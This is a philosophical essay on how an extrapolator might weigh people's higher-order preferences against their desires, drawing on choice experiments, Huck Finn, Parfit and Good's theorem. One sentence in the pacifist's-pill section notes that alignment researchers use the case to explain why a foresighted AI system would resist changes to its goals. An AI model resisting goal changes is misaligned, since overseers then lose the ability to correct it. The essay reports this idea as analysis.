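
When participants resolved a conflict in the laboratory, they usually kept the rule, but responses differed widely between rules. One rule requires that a person who picks a gamble from three options also pick it when one of the others is removed. Participants changed their choices in 78 percent of conflicts with this rule and dropped the rule in only 2 percent. These are percentages of conflicts, not of people, and one person could have as many as 22 conflicts to consider. For the independence rule, participants most often changed neither their choices nor the rule.

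People may leave a conflict unresolved just because they are tired. In a version of the experiment where participants had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 65 percent at their last. Some people may also have thought that a good rule can have exceptions. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite the view that someone can reasonably follow a rule in one case and her own judgment in another, without giving up either in general. The explanation matters for extrapolating a person's values, because a tired person might resolve the conflict after a rest, while someone who accepts exceptions has already resolved it.

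### Pressure and confusion

A participant might accept a rule because she thinks the experimenter wants her to. The reversed rules were a check on this. One of them requires a person who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer C to A. Only about 10 percent of the laboratory participants selected any given reversed rule, and when their choices conflicted with one, they were more likely to drop the rule than to change the choices. So they were not simply agreeing with every rule they were shown.

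A quarter of the online participants selected the reversed version of independence. When their choices conflicted with it, they changed the choices to fit it 31 percent of the time, the same proportion as for the real axiom. These participants tended to do worse on comprehension questions about the experiment, so they may not have been typical. Even so, the result suggests that some people change their choices to fit almost any rule they have selected. People with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices to fit the real axiom about twice as often as they dropped it, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often.

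Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time and found that participants selected all six standard rules more often than the reversed versions. When participants had broken a rule, however, they changed their choices to fit it clearly more often for the standard version than for the reversed version in only two of the six cases: the rule about unavailable options, and transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. For some other rules, there are too few data to tell. For example, participants changed their choices in 79 percent of conflicts with a rule called consistency, but there were only seven conflicts with its reversed version.

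Bayle and colleagues also repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about unavailable options. Participants who had selected and broken this rule changed their choices to correct an average of 21 percent of their violations, compared with 7 percent for the reversed rule. Both rates were lower than in the original laboratory data, where they were 71 percent for the real rule and 17 percent for the reversed one. For most violations in the online experiment, participants either changed nothing or dropped the rule.

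Bayle and colleagues think that people who keep violating independence are probably rejecting it, but they also suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of complicated rules. Someone who doesn't understand the violation hasn't taken a side in the conflict between levels, so only a person who rejects the rule after seeing what it requires has sided with her choice.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

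People may have good reasons to break a rule that looks attractive in a diagram. In an experiment in Bonn by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, 2026), two gambles each offered a 20 percent chance of €30. The first also offered a 42 percent chance of €9, compared with 38 percent for the second, so a rule called dominance favors the first. But the same random number determined what both gambles paid, and for a fifth of the possible numbers the first paid nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who would hate to miss out like that might knowingly choose the second.

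Herweg and colleagues suspected that the reversed rules had made the standard ones look better by comparison, so they left the reversed rules out. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and let people reconsider all their choices, not only those that conflicted with a rule. Only 40 percent of their participants initially selected branch independence, which requires Maya to make matching choices in Allais's problem, compared with 82 percent in the Ohio experiment. The experiments differed in several ways, so the reversed rules may not be the only reason for the gap, but people's acceptance of a principle clearly depends a good deal on how it is presented.

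In their main analysis, Herweg and colleagues studied how 237 people dealt with each of four rules, for a total of 948 cases. They classed 167 cases as intentional violations, in which the person broke the rule, kept breaking it after reconsidering, and in the end did not want it. They classed 73 as mistakes, in which the person broke the rule, then changed their choices to fit it and wanted to keep it. They conclude that about 70 percent of the clear violations were intentional.

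This result bears on whether the axioms are good standards for everyone, but it is less informative about how people handle conflicts between levels. Some of the intentional violations came from people who never wanted the rule, so their choices didn't conflict with a meta-preference. People who wanted a rule to the end and still broke it are in neither group, because Herweg and colleagues counted their cases as unclear.

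### What a changed choice shows

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat people's revised answers as a better guide to what they want, because people have more information when they give them. This is reasonable, but it means choosing an idealization procedure in which the person sees a rule beside the choices that break it, thinks for a minute or so, and answers. In the Osnabrück experiment, people read an argument instead, and overall compliance with the axiom did not improve. An extrapolator that relied on either experiment would still have to justify that experiment's procedure.

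A changed choice also doesn't prove that a higher-order preference prevailed. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage did not reason from the premise that rationality required him to satisfy his axiom, but looked at the gambles in a new way, somewhat as the table of tickets presents them, and found that he preferred C. If so, his first-order preference changed because he saw his options more clearly, and the rule only prompted him to look again. The experiments don't separate people like him from people who still preferred D but gave it up to follow the rule.

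Even when people follow the rule, they may do so because the choice mattered little to them. One participant in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment said that the choices that had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and that the participant had switched them all to what the rule would pick. A person who barely prefers one gamble to another gives up little by switching. We would expect her to switch if people weigh a rule against a choice, as Armstrong proposes, but also if the rule strictly overrides the choice. To distinguish these policies, an experimenter would have to make the lower-order preference stronger and see whether people still followed the rule.

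Suppose such an experiment found that nine people in ten always followed their rules. An extrapolator could then predict that Nora would probably side with her wish not to want revenge. But the finding would not show that she ought to, or that the extrapolator should overrule her if she turned out to be an exception. Dietrich and colleagues point out that inconsistency alone does not show which preference to correct. Maya could just as well switch from A to B as from D to C.

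### Defending opinions they never held

Nora's grudge also matters to her in a way that a $30 gamble does not. She might change a bet to follow a rule she learned ten minutes ago, but still refuse to give up her anger for a principle she has held all her life. Or she might follow the principle more faithfully than the rule, because it is part of how she sees herself. We can't tell from experiments with gambles which is more likely.

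In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tested whether people noticed changes to their stated moral opinions, not how they resolved a conflict. They asked 160 people to rate their agreement with statements about general moral principles or current controversies. They then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place, so that someone who had agreed that an act was permissible now seemed to have agreed that it was not. When asked to explain their answers, 69 percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier.

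Some of them may have noticed and been too embarrassed to say so. But Strandberg and colleagues found in 2018 that the effect can last. They used a similar trick on political opinions in two experiments, with 140 and 232 people. In the first, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their opinions had shifted toward the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also argued for those answers, and the second experiment confirmed this.

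An extrapolator who asked Nora to explain why she wants to be forgiving might therefore strengthen that wish, or even help create it. He could ask for her views before asking for her reasons, and compare those views with what she says a week later. If her views had changed, he would still have to decide whether she had discovered what she valued or talked herself into valuing it.

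## Higher-order preferences that deserve less authority

A person's considered view of his desires can be worse than the desires themselves. Philosophers often illustrate this with Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, a boy who helps an enslaved man named Jim run away down the Mississippi. As they near the free states, Huck decides that he is doing a terrible wrong to Jim's owner, Miss Watson. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to give Jim up and says he is white. Afterward he despises himself for being weak.

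Huck tries to "brace up" and let his conscience move him instead of his affection for Jim. This is a second-order volition in Frankfurt's sense, unlike his judgment that he should turn Jim in, which is about what to do rather than about his desires. An extrapolator who always gave priority to higher-order preferences would send Jim back to slavery.

### Conscience and sympathy

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means any fellow feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to bring misfortune on someone. All of Huck's reasons support his conscience. He reminds himself that Miss Watson never did him any harm and that he could have told somebody about Jim. When Jim calls Huck his only friend, Huck feels sick but doesn't weigh the claims of friendship.

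Bennett compares Huck with two men who had worse principles and did not let pity correct them. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, praised his men for remaining "decent fellows" while carrying out mass murder. He wanted them to keep their human sympathies but act against them. The theologian Jonathan Edwards taught that the saints in heaven will feel no pity for the damned, because they will know that God feels none. Both men had views about how far pity should guide people, and pity would have been a better guide than those views.

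Even so, Bennett doesn't recommend always following sympathy. A mother whose sick child clings to her and screams should still hand the child to the doctor. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed and their sympathy fails. Bennett advises checking principles against sympathies without giving sympathy a "blank cheque". Experience in the First World War turned the poet Wilfred Owen from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. But Bennett thinks someone fighting for the Allies in the Second World War would have been right not to let its horrors change his principles in this way.

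Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts that Huck's sympathies are a reliable check. Late in the novel, Huck and Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from a locked cabin, but they leave him there for three weeks so that Tom can act out an adventure story. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, and when he damages his teeth on it, Huck is pleased with how well the trick worked. Earlier, when Jim talks about rescuing his children, Huck pities their owner rather than the children. The morality Huck grew up with has shaped his sympathies as well as his principles, so an extrapolator can't discard the principles and simply trust the sympathies.

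### Acting against one's best judgment

*Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) notes that, on Bennett's account, when sympathy wins out over morality, irrationality also wins out over reason. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly sees more reason in what Huck does. She thinks he can't turn Jim in because he has come to perceive Jim as a person like himself, without consciously drawing that conclusion. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder, 1999) calls such cases "inverse akrasia". Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgment, and it is inverse when the act is right and the judgment is wrong.

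In a paper from 2000, Arpaly argued that acting against one's best judgment can also be more rational than following it. Her example is Emily, a graduate student who believes she ought to finish her doctorate in chemistry. Emily becomes restless and unhappy because the work doesn't suit her talents or interests, but she never thinks this through. One day she quits on impulse and blames herself for being irrational. Arpaly thinks Emily quit rationally, because she was responding to good reasons even though she had not deliberated about them. In her later book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), Arpaly says that following one's best judgment can be significantly irrational in cases where acting against it would be "only trivially so".

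Arpaly isn't advising people to ignore their best judgment. Emily could not use the advice "quit if your judgment is wrong", because as long as she holds the judgment, she thinks it is right. Bennett makes a similar point about morality. Nobody can coherently call his own current principles bad, though he can be confident that some of them could be improved. *acting rationally* (2019), a summary of Arpaly's paper, draws a more modest practical lesson, that a feeling of dissatisfaction during deliberation may come from a good reason one has overlooked. The extrapolator is better placed than Emily, because he can compare her reasons for staying with the causes of her unhappiness. He may find that her unhappiness reflects more of the relevant facts than her reasons for staying do.

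He must identify the causes correctly, though. Clarke suggests that Huck may have unconsciously concluded only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than other slaves. This suggestion and Arpaly's account explain Huck's lie to the slave hunters equally well. But recognizing that Jim is fully a person might lead Huck, on further reflection, to oppose slavery, while the weaker conclusion would give him no reason to. Near the end of the novel, Huck decides that Jim is "white inside", which lets him admire Jim without changing his opinion of other enslaved people.

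Arpaly and Schroeder think praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an act fit with the person's whole personality. They judge fit by how deep these attitudes are and how little they conflict with other deep attitudes, not by whether they are higher-order. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes a wider group of views on which people's true values may be ones they have never endorsed or even noticed. Such views can explain why Huck's affection for Jim might be more truly his own than his conscience. But depth doesn't make an attitude a good guide, since Himmler's principles seem to have been deep too.

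### Six reasons to discount a wish

People can acquire higher-order preferences in an oppressive setting. Suppose a woman grew up in a town where people mocked ambitious girls, and she now wishes she didn't want to run the company she works for. Her wish, like Clara's gratitude, is weak evidence, because her upbringing would probably have produced it whether or not it was right. It could still be right. An extrapolator who threw out everything Huck learned in Missouri might lose the boy's honesty along with his respect for slave owners' property.

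A wish can also adapt to what is out of reach. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose a man rejected by every drama school now thinks acting is a vain profession and wishes he had no interest in it. If he would change his mind if a school accepted him tomorrow, his low opinion of acting is probably sour grapes. Elster distinguished this unnoticed adjustment from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. Another rejected applicant might still admire actors but want to stop longing for a career he can't have. He too might drop that wish if a school accepted him, but he has not deceived himself about acting, and a friend could reasonably help him move on.

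Some wishes are really about other people's approval. Knobe imagines a woman named Sandra who has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because her friends use it and she wants to fit in. If they gave up heroin for hiking, she would no longer have a reason to want to lose her aversion. An extrapolator should take her desire for company seriously, but he has no reason to give her aversion less weight. The case is different for a man who wants to be more patient partly so that his children will admire him, but who would want this even if they never noticed.

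Frankfurt's physician wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can better understand his patients. He may hold this wish strongly and have thought about it carefully, so the other reasons for discounting a wish may not apply. Yet his wish gives the craving no authority over what he does. If an extrapolator recorded the wish as an endorsement of the craving, Armstrong's formula would give the craving more weight, and the extrapolator might bring the physician the drug. To avoid this mistake, the extrapolator could ask whether the physician would be just as happy to gain the same understanding without the craving. If so, the wish should keep its full weight as a wish to understand, but it should not count in favor of taking the drug.

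Weak wishes have little effect if the extrapolator weighs preferences by strength, so they are easy to handle. Vague wishes are harder because they can also be strong. A man may desperately want to become a better person without having any idea which of his desires should change. A priest and a personal trainer would probably interpret his wish differently. The more an extrapolator has to fill in, the more the result reflects the extrapolator's values rather than the man's.

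Finally, people may not know what the change they want would be like. A competitive runner who hates losing may wish she didn't care about winning. But she has cared about it since she was six, and she can't tell whether she would enjoy running more or give it up. It makes more sense to help her find out than to give her wish less weight by some fixed amount. She could talk to people who have stopped competing, or spend a season running without a watch. A longer trial might be less useful, because after five years of not caring she would be judging the change with the indifference she had wanted to test.

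### Which side looks like the real self

People who discount someone else's wishes may just be siding with the desires they approve of. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found a similar tendency in how people think about the "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of a person. In their first study, 130 participants read short descriptions of people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way, such as switching to a different kind of computer. Participants were more likely to say that a change came from a person's true self if it was morally good.

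Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated this study with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones. They could attribute each change to the true self, to the "surface self", meaning things the person had learned from society or other people, or to neither. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones.

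The difference was especially large for alcoholism. About 65 percent of those who read about a change for the better attributed it to the true self. Of those who read about a change for the worse, only 35 percent did, while 60 percent chose the surface self. Not every case fitted the pattern. For example, participants were more likely to see a boss's true self in a change for the worse. When they rated the two selves on separate scales, they gave the surface self almost the same score for good and bad changes. So they seem to think that good traits belong more to the true self, not that bad traits come from society more than good ones do.

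In their second study, Newman and colleagues asked 201 people about changes that liberals and conservatives tend to judge differently. Some changes were toward values the researchers classed as liberal, such as a sexist person becoming egalitarian, and others were toward conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious. Lee and Feldman also repeated this study, with the same 803 participants. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on a nine-point scale, that the person's true self had emerged.

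| | Liberal participants | Conservative participants |
|---|---|---|
| Changes toward liberal values | 6.11 | 5.57 |
| Changes toward conservative values | 4.89 | 6.63 |

Both groups read the same stories, but each saw more of the true self in changes toward its own values. This interaction was much larger than in the original study. Newman and colleagues found a similar split when they described a man who is attracted to men but believes homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to place his true self in the attraction, and conservatives in the belief.

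This last case is the closest to a conflict between levels, and it should worry an extrapolator because people with different values could read it differently. A liberal could say that the man absorbed his belief from an oppressive church, while a conservative could say that he is struggling against a temptation he sincerely rejects. Each might think they had discovered something about the man when they had only applied their own values. One of them may still be right, since one side of a conflict may really be a product of oppression. But an extrapolator's confidence that one side is the real person is poor evidence that it is.

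Knobe tries to remove this influence with a case in which neither desire seems good or bad. Sandra is now an undergraduate who longs to study one subject but concludes, whenever she reflects, that she should study another. She wants to stop wanting the first. Knobe reports that in such cases most people see the unreflective desire as closer to the true self. So ordinary opinion doesn't support giving reflection automatic priority. It also doesn't settle which subject Sandra should study, because people can think a desire is deeply hers and still advise her not to follow it.

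An extrapolator can reduce the risk of favoring his own views by choosing his tests before he knows which desire they will count against. He can also imagine that the same history had produced the opposite desire. If he would distrust a woman's wish to be forgiving because her father bullied her into it, he should ask whether he would equally distrust a wish to stand up for herself if her father had bullied her into that.

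### Dai and Armstrong on bad meta-preferences

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI alignment, raised a more general objection in an online exchange with Armstrong. Armstrong's method uses each person's meta-preferences to determine what that person values. Dai would worry less about this if the person were a careful philosopher such as William MacAskill, but thinks many people have terrible meta-preferences. Even meta-preferences that aren't terrible may differ enough to lead people to different values. If there are moral truths that hold for everyone, these people can't all be right. Dai concluded that avoiding a terrible outcome might require "metaphilosophical paternalism", which would mean not letting people decide entirely for themselves how to work out their values.

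Armstrong replied that when someone's meta-preferences are terrible, he would give more weight to the person's ordinary preferences. He also wanted to guard against meta-preferences that people hold confidently but in ignorance. He was less troubled by disagreement, because he thought the moral facts might differ from person to person. He said he would defer to a particular theory of morality if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but thought this very unlikely.

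Dai also asked what the method would do with MacAskill, who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. To follow that wish, an AI system would apparently have to learn how to do philosophy well. Armstrong said one could simulate MacAskill until MacAskill thought he had found a good method. But Armstrong expected his own system to produce something less satisfying. MacAskill would probably understand why it had come out that way, but he would find parts of it ad hoc and the whole less coherent than he would like. Armstrong considers such a result adequate.

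Armstrong's first reply would help with Huck, whose affection for Jim is better than his conscience. But someone has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible. If the designers decide, they are practicing some of the paternalism Dai asked for, and the true-self experiments suggest that they will be too quick to condemn meta-preferences that conflict with their own morals. If the decision is based on the person's other preferences, the method works only if those are better than the meta-preferences in question, so it would not help with a man whose desires are as cruel as his principles.

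Part of Dai's objection stands even if no moral truths hold for everyone. If Sandra wants company and a long life, her wish to lose her aversion to heroin is bad by her own standards, and an idealizing subjectivist can discount it for that reason. But a subjectivist can't discount a cruel man's meta-preferences merely because they are cruel, whereas Dai could if cruelty is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

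### Whether discounting restarts the regress

A defender of strict override might answer that all of this discounting is itself higher-order. Anyone who decides that Sandra's second-order wish should count for less is judging that wish, seemingly at the third level. We can then ask whether that judgment deserves any authority, since the person making it may also have absorbed it from an oppressive setting or hold it to impress other people.

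In some cases, though, the extrapolator doesn't have to overrule anything. The physician's wish never included approval of taking the drug, so giving the craving no extra weight just interprets the wish correctly. Sandra would drop her wish if her friends changed their habits. The runner may be wrong about what life without her competitiveness would be like, and whether she is wrong doesn't depend on the level of anyone's desires. The extrapolator does have to assume that wishes based on mistakes should count for less, but nearly everyone who idealizes preferences already does.

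Oppression is a harder case, because the extrapolator needs a standard for telling a bad upbringing from a good one. If he takes the standard from the woman who grew up among people who mocked ambitious girls, he may be relying on what they taught her. If he uses his own, he relies on something outside her attitudes. The historical theories of autonomy had the same difficulty with Clara. Judging which adjustments to disappointment are reasonable also requires a standard, but there the person's own opinion of self-deception may supply one.

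Doubts about a higher-order preference don't have to come from a still higher one. On Bennett's account, someone can see what a principle leads to and become unable to hold it. Owen, for example, didn't need a rule about when to discount patriotic principles. Likewise, a woman with poor eyesight doesn't need a superior sense to learn that her eyes are unreliable. She can read the optician's report herself and check it by asking a friend to read it to her.

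If a preference's authority depends on how it arose, what it rests on and how it compares with the person's other attitudes, then a preference at any level can have authority or lack it. The extrapolator has to judge each preference individually. He doesn't need an endless series of higher-order desires to do this, though he may have to stop before he has checked everything, and he may stop in the wrong place.

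A rule for discounting preferences can also fail its own test. If an overbearing therapist pressured Nora into distrusting every wish she had acquired under pressure, she would have the same reason to distrust the rule itself. That gives her a reason to look for independent support for the rule, such as cases in which people later regretted wishes they had acquired under pressure, but it doesn't show that pressure is harmless.

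### Testing Nora's wish

Some of these tests apply to Nora's wish not to want revenge. If her parents punished all anger, including anger at real mistreatment, her wish is weak evidence about whether her current anger is justified. If they let her be angry but explained why they disliked grudges, and let her argue back, there is less reason to discount her wish.

Nora's wish to stop wanting revenge might also be sour grapes. Suppose she can't get even because she can't prove the analysis was hers. The extrapolator could ask how she would feel about revenge if she found an old email that proved it. To see whether the wish is about approval, he could ask whether she would mind being vengeful if nobody found out. She may also want to be rid of the desire only because imagining her revenge keeps her awake. In that case sleeping well would satisfy her, and the wish is no objection to revenge.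 And if she has never let go of a grudge without also letting people take advantage of her, she may not know what forgiving her colleague would be like.

In the earlier numerical example, peace outscored revenge by only 5 to 4.8 with Nora's wish included, so even a modest reduction in the wish's weight would reverse the result. An extrapolator who disapproved of revenge would therefore be tempted to find nothing wrong with the wish, while one who admired people who fight back would be tempted to find many faults in it.

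He should also apply the tests to her desire for revenge. Perhaps her friends have been calling her a pushover, and half of it comes from wanting to impress them. If he halves only the wish, revenge wins, as it did when Nora distrusted the wish. If he also halves the desire for revenge, it falls from 6 to 3. The weakened wish then reduces it to 2.7, so peace wins easily.

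## Keeping one's values and improving them

If Nora spent the next month with her aunt, she might no longer understand why she had minded so much about her colleague. She would probably call that a loss today, because she thinks her work is worth defending, but afterward she would probably call it growing up. Larger changes, such as leaving a religion or becoming a parent, can look just as different before and after. An extrapolator has to decide which changes to let the imagined Nora go through, and it matters a great deal whether he judges them by her current values or by the ones she would end up with.

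### The pacifist's pill

Suppose someone offers a pacifist a pill that would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing his other values. He refuses because he expects that he would kill people if he took it, and he doesn't want people to die. He doesn't need a meta-preference for keeping his values, because caring about the victims is reason enough to refuse. Alignment researchers use this case to explain why an AI system that can foresee its own behavior would normally resist changes to its goals.

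There are exceptions. On LessWrong, erratio asks about a pacifist who has a serial killer hiding under his bed, or who is the only person able to kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous AI system. Whether he should take the pill depends on what his pacifism is about. If he wants as few killings as possible, he should take it whenever he expects it to prevent more killings than it causes. If he wants above all never to kill anyone himself, he should refuse even then.

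The same reasoning supports keeping bad values. If Huck Finn had foreseen that a raft trip would leave him unable to turn Jim in, he could have stayed ashore for the sake of Miss Watson's property. The reasoning also seems to count against personal growth, which most people want. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched life. He would be less closely connected to his earlier self, but he thinks the improvements would outweigh this loss.

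Yet Parfit would greatly regret ceasing to love the people he loves, or replacing his strongest aims with others, even if the change happened gradually. These attitudes are consistent, because his fear of flying gets in the way of things he values, while his love for particular people is one of those things. Much of what people call growth is like losing a fear of flying. The pacifist could welcome such growth too, and would gladly take a pill that made him braver at protests.

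Other growth does change what a person values. A woman who was a snob at twenty may be glad that she now judges people by their kindness. But she is using her current values to judge the change, and if she had become a worse snob, she might have been equally pleased. If she always judges this way, her past will look like steady progress and any future change will look like decline. It would be a remarkable coincidence if her values were at their best today, so she should probably trust her past changes a little less, or fear future ones a little less, or both.

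### Choosing for a later self

Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks her to revoke the document as a corrupted later self.

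In middle age he does ask. Normally, someone who receives a promise can release the other person from it. A general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order can still call off the attack. This may not hold when something impairs a person's judgment, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold, but nothing impairs the Russian's. Parfit thinks the wife could still plausibly consider herself bound. She made her promise to the young man she married, and she may believe that he has, in a sense, ceased to exist and so can't release her.

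It is easy to sympathize with her, partly because the young man's ideals are attractive. Suppose he had been a harsh landlord who made her promise never to let him give the land away, and middle age had softened him. Few people would want her to keep that promise. The older man might also have learned that moneylenders would take the land from the peasants within a year, in which case revoking the document might serve his old ideals better than keeping it. The young man could have asked his wife for a more careful promise, that she would refuse unless he gave her a reason he would have accepted when he was young.

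L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about changes that people can't properly imagine in advance, such as having a first child or becoming a vampire. A person can learn what such an experience is like only by having it, and it also changes what she cares about. A woman therefore can't decide whether to have a child just by imagining how much she would enjoy it. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover that life and the preferences that come with it.

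Paul would allow the pacifist to refuse his pill without trying it, since some outcomes, such as being eaten by a shark, are clearly bad whatever it is like to experience them. Her question is less useful to the Russian. He doesn't want to discover what sort of man wealth would make him, and even if he did, the peasants would need the land just as much.

Agnes Callard thinks treating such changes as single decisions is misleading. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about it, so she can't fully state her reason for going, and she may have to bribe herself with chocolate to stay awake. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic", meaning that they depend partly on what the student can appreciate now and partly on a value she expects to understand better later. Whether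 her efforts succeed depends on the standards of the listener she is trying to become.

On this view, the pacifist who swallowed the pill would not be aspiring to anything, because he would do none of the work and has no inkling of anything good in murder. Callard would probably tell the Russian to keep working at his ideals, perhaps by living among the peasants, and not only to restrict what he can do later. But Clara also spent two years working toward a way of life she could at first only partly appreciate. Callard can answer more easily than an idealizing subjectivist that the community had nothing of value to teach her.

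Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes scoring each option by a weighted average of its value to each self. Suppose giving the land away is worth 10 to the young Russian and 0 to his middle-aged self, while keeping it is worth 0 and 8. If the young man's values have weight *w* and the older man's have 1 − *w*, giving the land away scores 10*w* and keeping it scores 8(1 − *w*), so he should give it away if *w* is above 4/9. If he weighted each set of values by how long he would hold it, say five years for the first and thirty for the second, *w* would be 1/7 and he should keep the land.

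Pettigrew does not insist on one set of weights, and he allows a person to give more weight to selves closely connected to the present one. That would help the young Russian, but his choice of weights would then settle the question. Giving every self the same weight would be risky, because a pill that made the pacifist love killing intensely enough would create a later self whose enthusiasm outweighed his present horror.

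*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a gentler pill, which would raise a man's well-being by replacing his particular attachments. It argues that taking the pill would not be better for him if he cares more about those attachments than about the gain. It predicts that most utilitarians would disagree and say that other people should in principle make him take it, if that were the only alternative and nobody else were affected.

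### When free information can do harm

Reflection seems safer than a pill because people usually expect to choose better when they know more. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967. Suppose a woman can stay in her present job, which is worth 3 to her, or take one abroad, which is worth 10 if she likes the city and −6 if she doesn't. She thinks these are equally likely, so the job abroad averages 2, and without more information she stays. A free visit would tell her whether she likes the city. She would then take the job half the time and get 10, and otherwise stay and get 3, for an average of 6.5.

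In general, if *U*(*a*) is the value of an act *a* and *e* is what she might learn, then

E[max E(*U*(*a*) | *e*)] ≥ max E[*U*(*a*)],

where E is the expected value and each maximum is over the acts available to her. On the left, she picks the best act after learning *e*. On the right, she picks one act and keeps to it whatever *e* turns out to be. The left side can't be lower, because after learning *e* she could always choose the act she would have chosen anyway.

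The proof uses the same *U* before and after she learns. If the visit gave her a taste for nightlife and made her care less about her children, she would choose by a different *U*. She could no longer rely on ignoring what she had learned, because she would use the new *U* to decide whether to ignore it.

Suppose Nora could settle matters with her colleague today in a way that is worth 6 by her present values. A month of reflection would probably lead her to a choice worth 10. But there is a probability *p* that the month would change her values and lead to a choice worth −15 by the values she has now. Reflecting is then worth

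10(1 − *p*) − 15*p* = 10 − 25*p*,

which is more than 6 only if *p* is below 0.16. At 10 percent, reflecting is worth 7.5 and she should do it. At 20 percent it is worth 5 and she should act now.

These figures all use Nora's present values. The changed Nora might think her choice was worth 12. If the extrapolator used 12 instead of −15, reflection would be better than acting now no matter how likely the change was. He then couldn't count any change of values as a risk if it left her pleased with the result.

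Some reflection only makes a person's values clearer. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both want it. At first they expect any gain for one to be a loss for the other. Neither acquires a new aim, but they then realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can do better by sharing.

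London and Mohseni prove that a person can expect to gain from this sort of reflection. A choice such as "take a holiday" is a bundle of more specific choices. If a woman treats it as an even mix of a week in a city, worth 8, and a week at the beach, worth 2, she values it at 5. Once she distinguishes the two, she can pick the city. The proof requires that her present valuation of each option equal the average of the valuations she expects to have after reflecting. She may expect to change her mind, but she can't predict in which direction. The pacifist doesn't meet this condition because he knows how the pill would change his values.

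Random influences can satisfy it, though. Suppose Maya values one job at 6 and another at 5. She is about to read a silly magazine article that will leave her valuing the first job at either 10 or 2, with equal probability, so the average is still 6. By her later valuations, the job she takes will be worth 10 half the time and 5 half the time, an average of 7.5. By her present valuations, the average is only 5.5, because half the time the article will lead her to take the job she now values less. The apparent gain is real only if the article shows her something about the job that she would have wanted to know. London and Mohseni say that their results are about commitments a person already endorses and can make more precise, which they distinguish from transformative experiences. Before Nora can rely on their theorem, she needs to know whether her month would make such a commitment more precise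 or be a transformative experience.

Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false even when values stay fixed. They think people should instead make what they do depend on the answer to a question, and that gathering information first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. This is good advice for Nora too. Reflecting makes sense if her decision will then depend on what her colleague did, but not if it will depend only on whose spare room she stayed in. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem also fails for people with imprecise beliefs or desires, given some plausible theories of how they should choose. These people probably include Nora, who can't say exactly how much she values forgiveness.

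### Insight and manipulation

To estimate *p*, Nora needs a way to tell whether a change in her values would come from insight or manipulation. Two imaginary cases show how hard this is. In one, a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false statements or logical errors. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether to read it. In the other, people who try a machine that produces intense bliss come to believe that time in the machine is the best thing in life. The machine affects the brain much as travel, good food and falling in love do, only more strongly.

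One test is whether the method would have worked for any content. If a speaker could have persuaded a crowd of the opposite just as easily, the merits of the crowd's new opinion had little to do with why the crowd adopted it. But the novel may pass this test, since it may work only because of what it says about egoism. Some harmless influences fail the test. A man who loves his hometown would probably have loved another town if he had grown up there, but nobody concludes that his parents manipulated him by raising him where they did.

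Another test is whether the change depends on falsehood. This test detects much real manipulation, including Clara's belief that people outside her community are corrupt, but not the novel or the machine. A true but one-sided account can also mislead. An altruist who reads only about charities that failed may give up on charity without believing anything false.

A person can also ask whether she would approve of the influence before undergoing it. The altruist would refuse to read the novel if she knew what it would do to her, and most people who care about more than pleasure would refuse to try the machine. But Huck would have disapproved of getting to know Jim. This test protects whatever values a person already has, including the ones most in need of change. The result also depends on how the influence is described. The altruist may approve of reading serious novels and accepting whatever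 conclusions they lead her to, but disapprove of reading the novel that will make her an egoist.

| Influence | Would it work for other content? | Does it depend on falsehood? | Would the person approve beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker who can persuade people of anything | Yes | Sometimes | Probably not |
| Growing up in a town | Yes | No | A child can't say |
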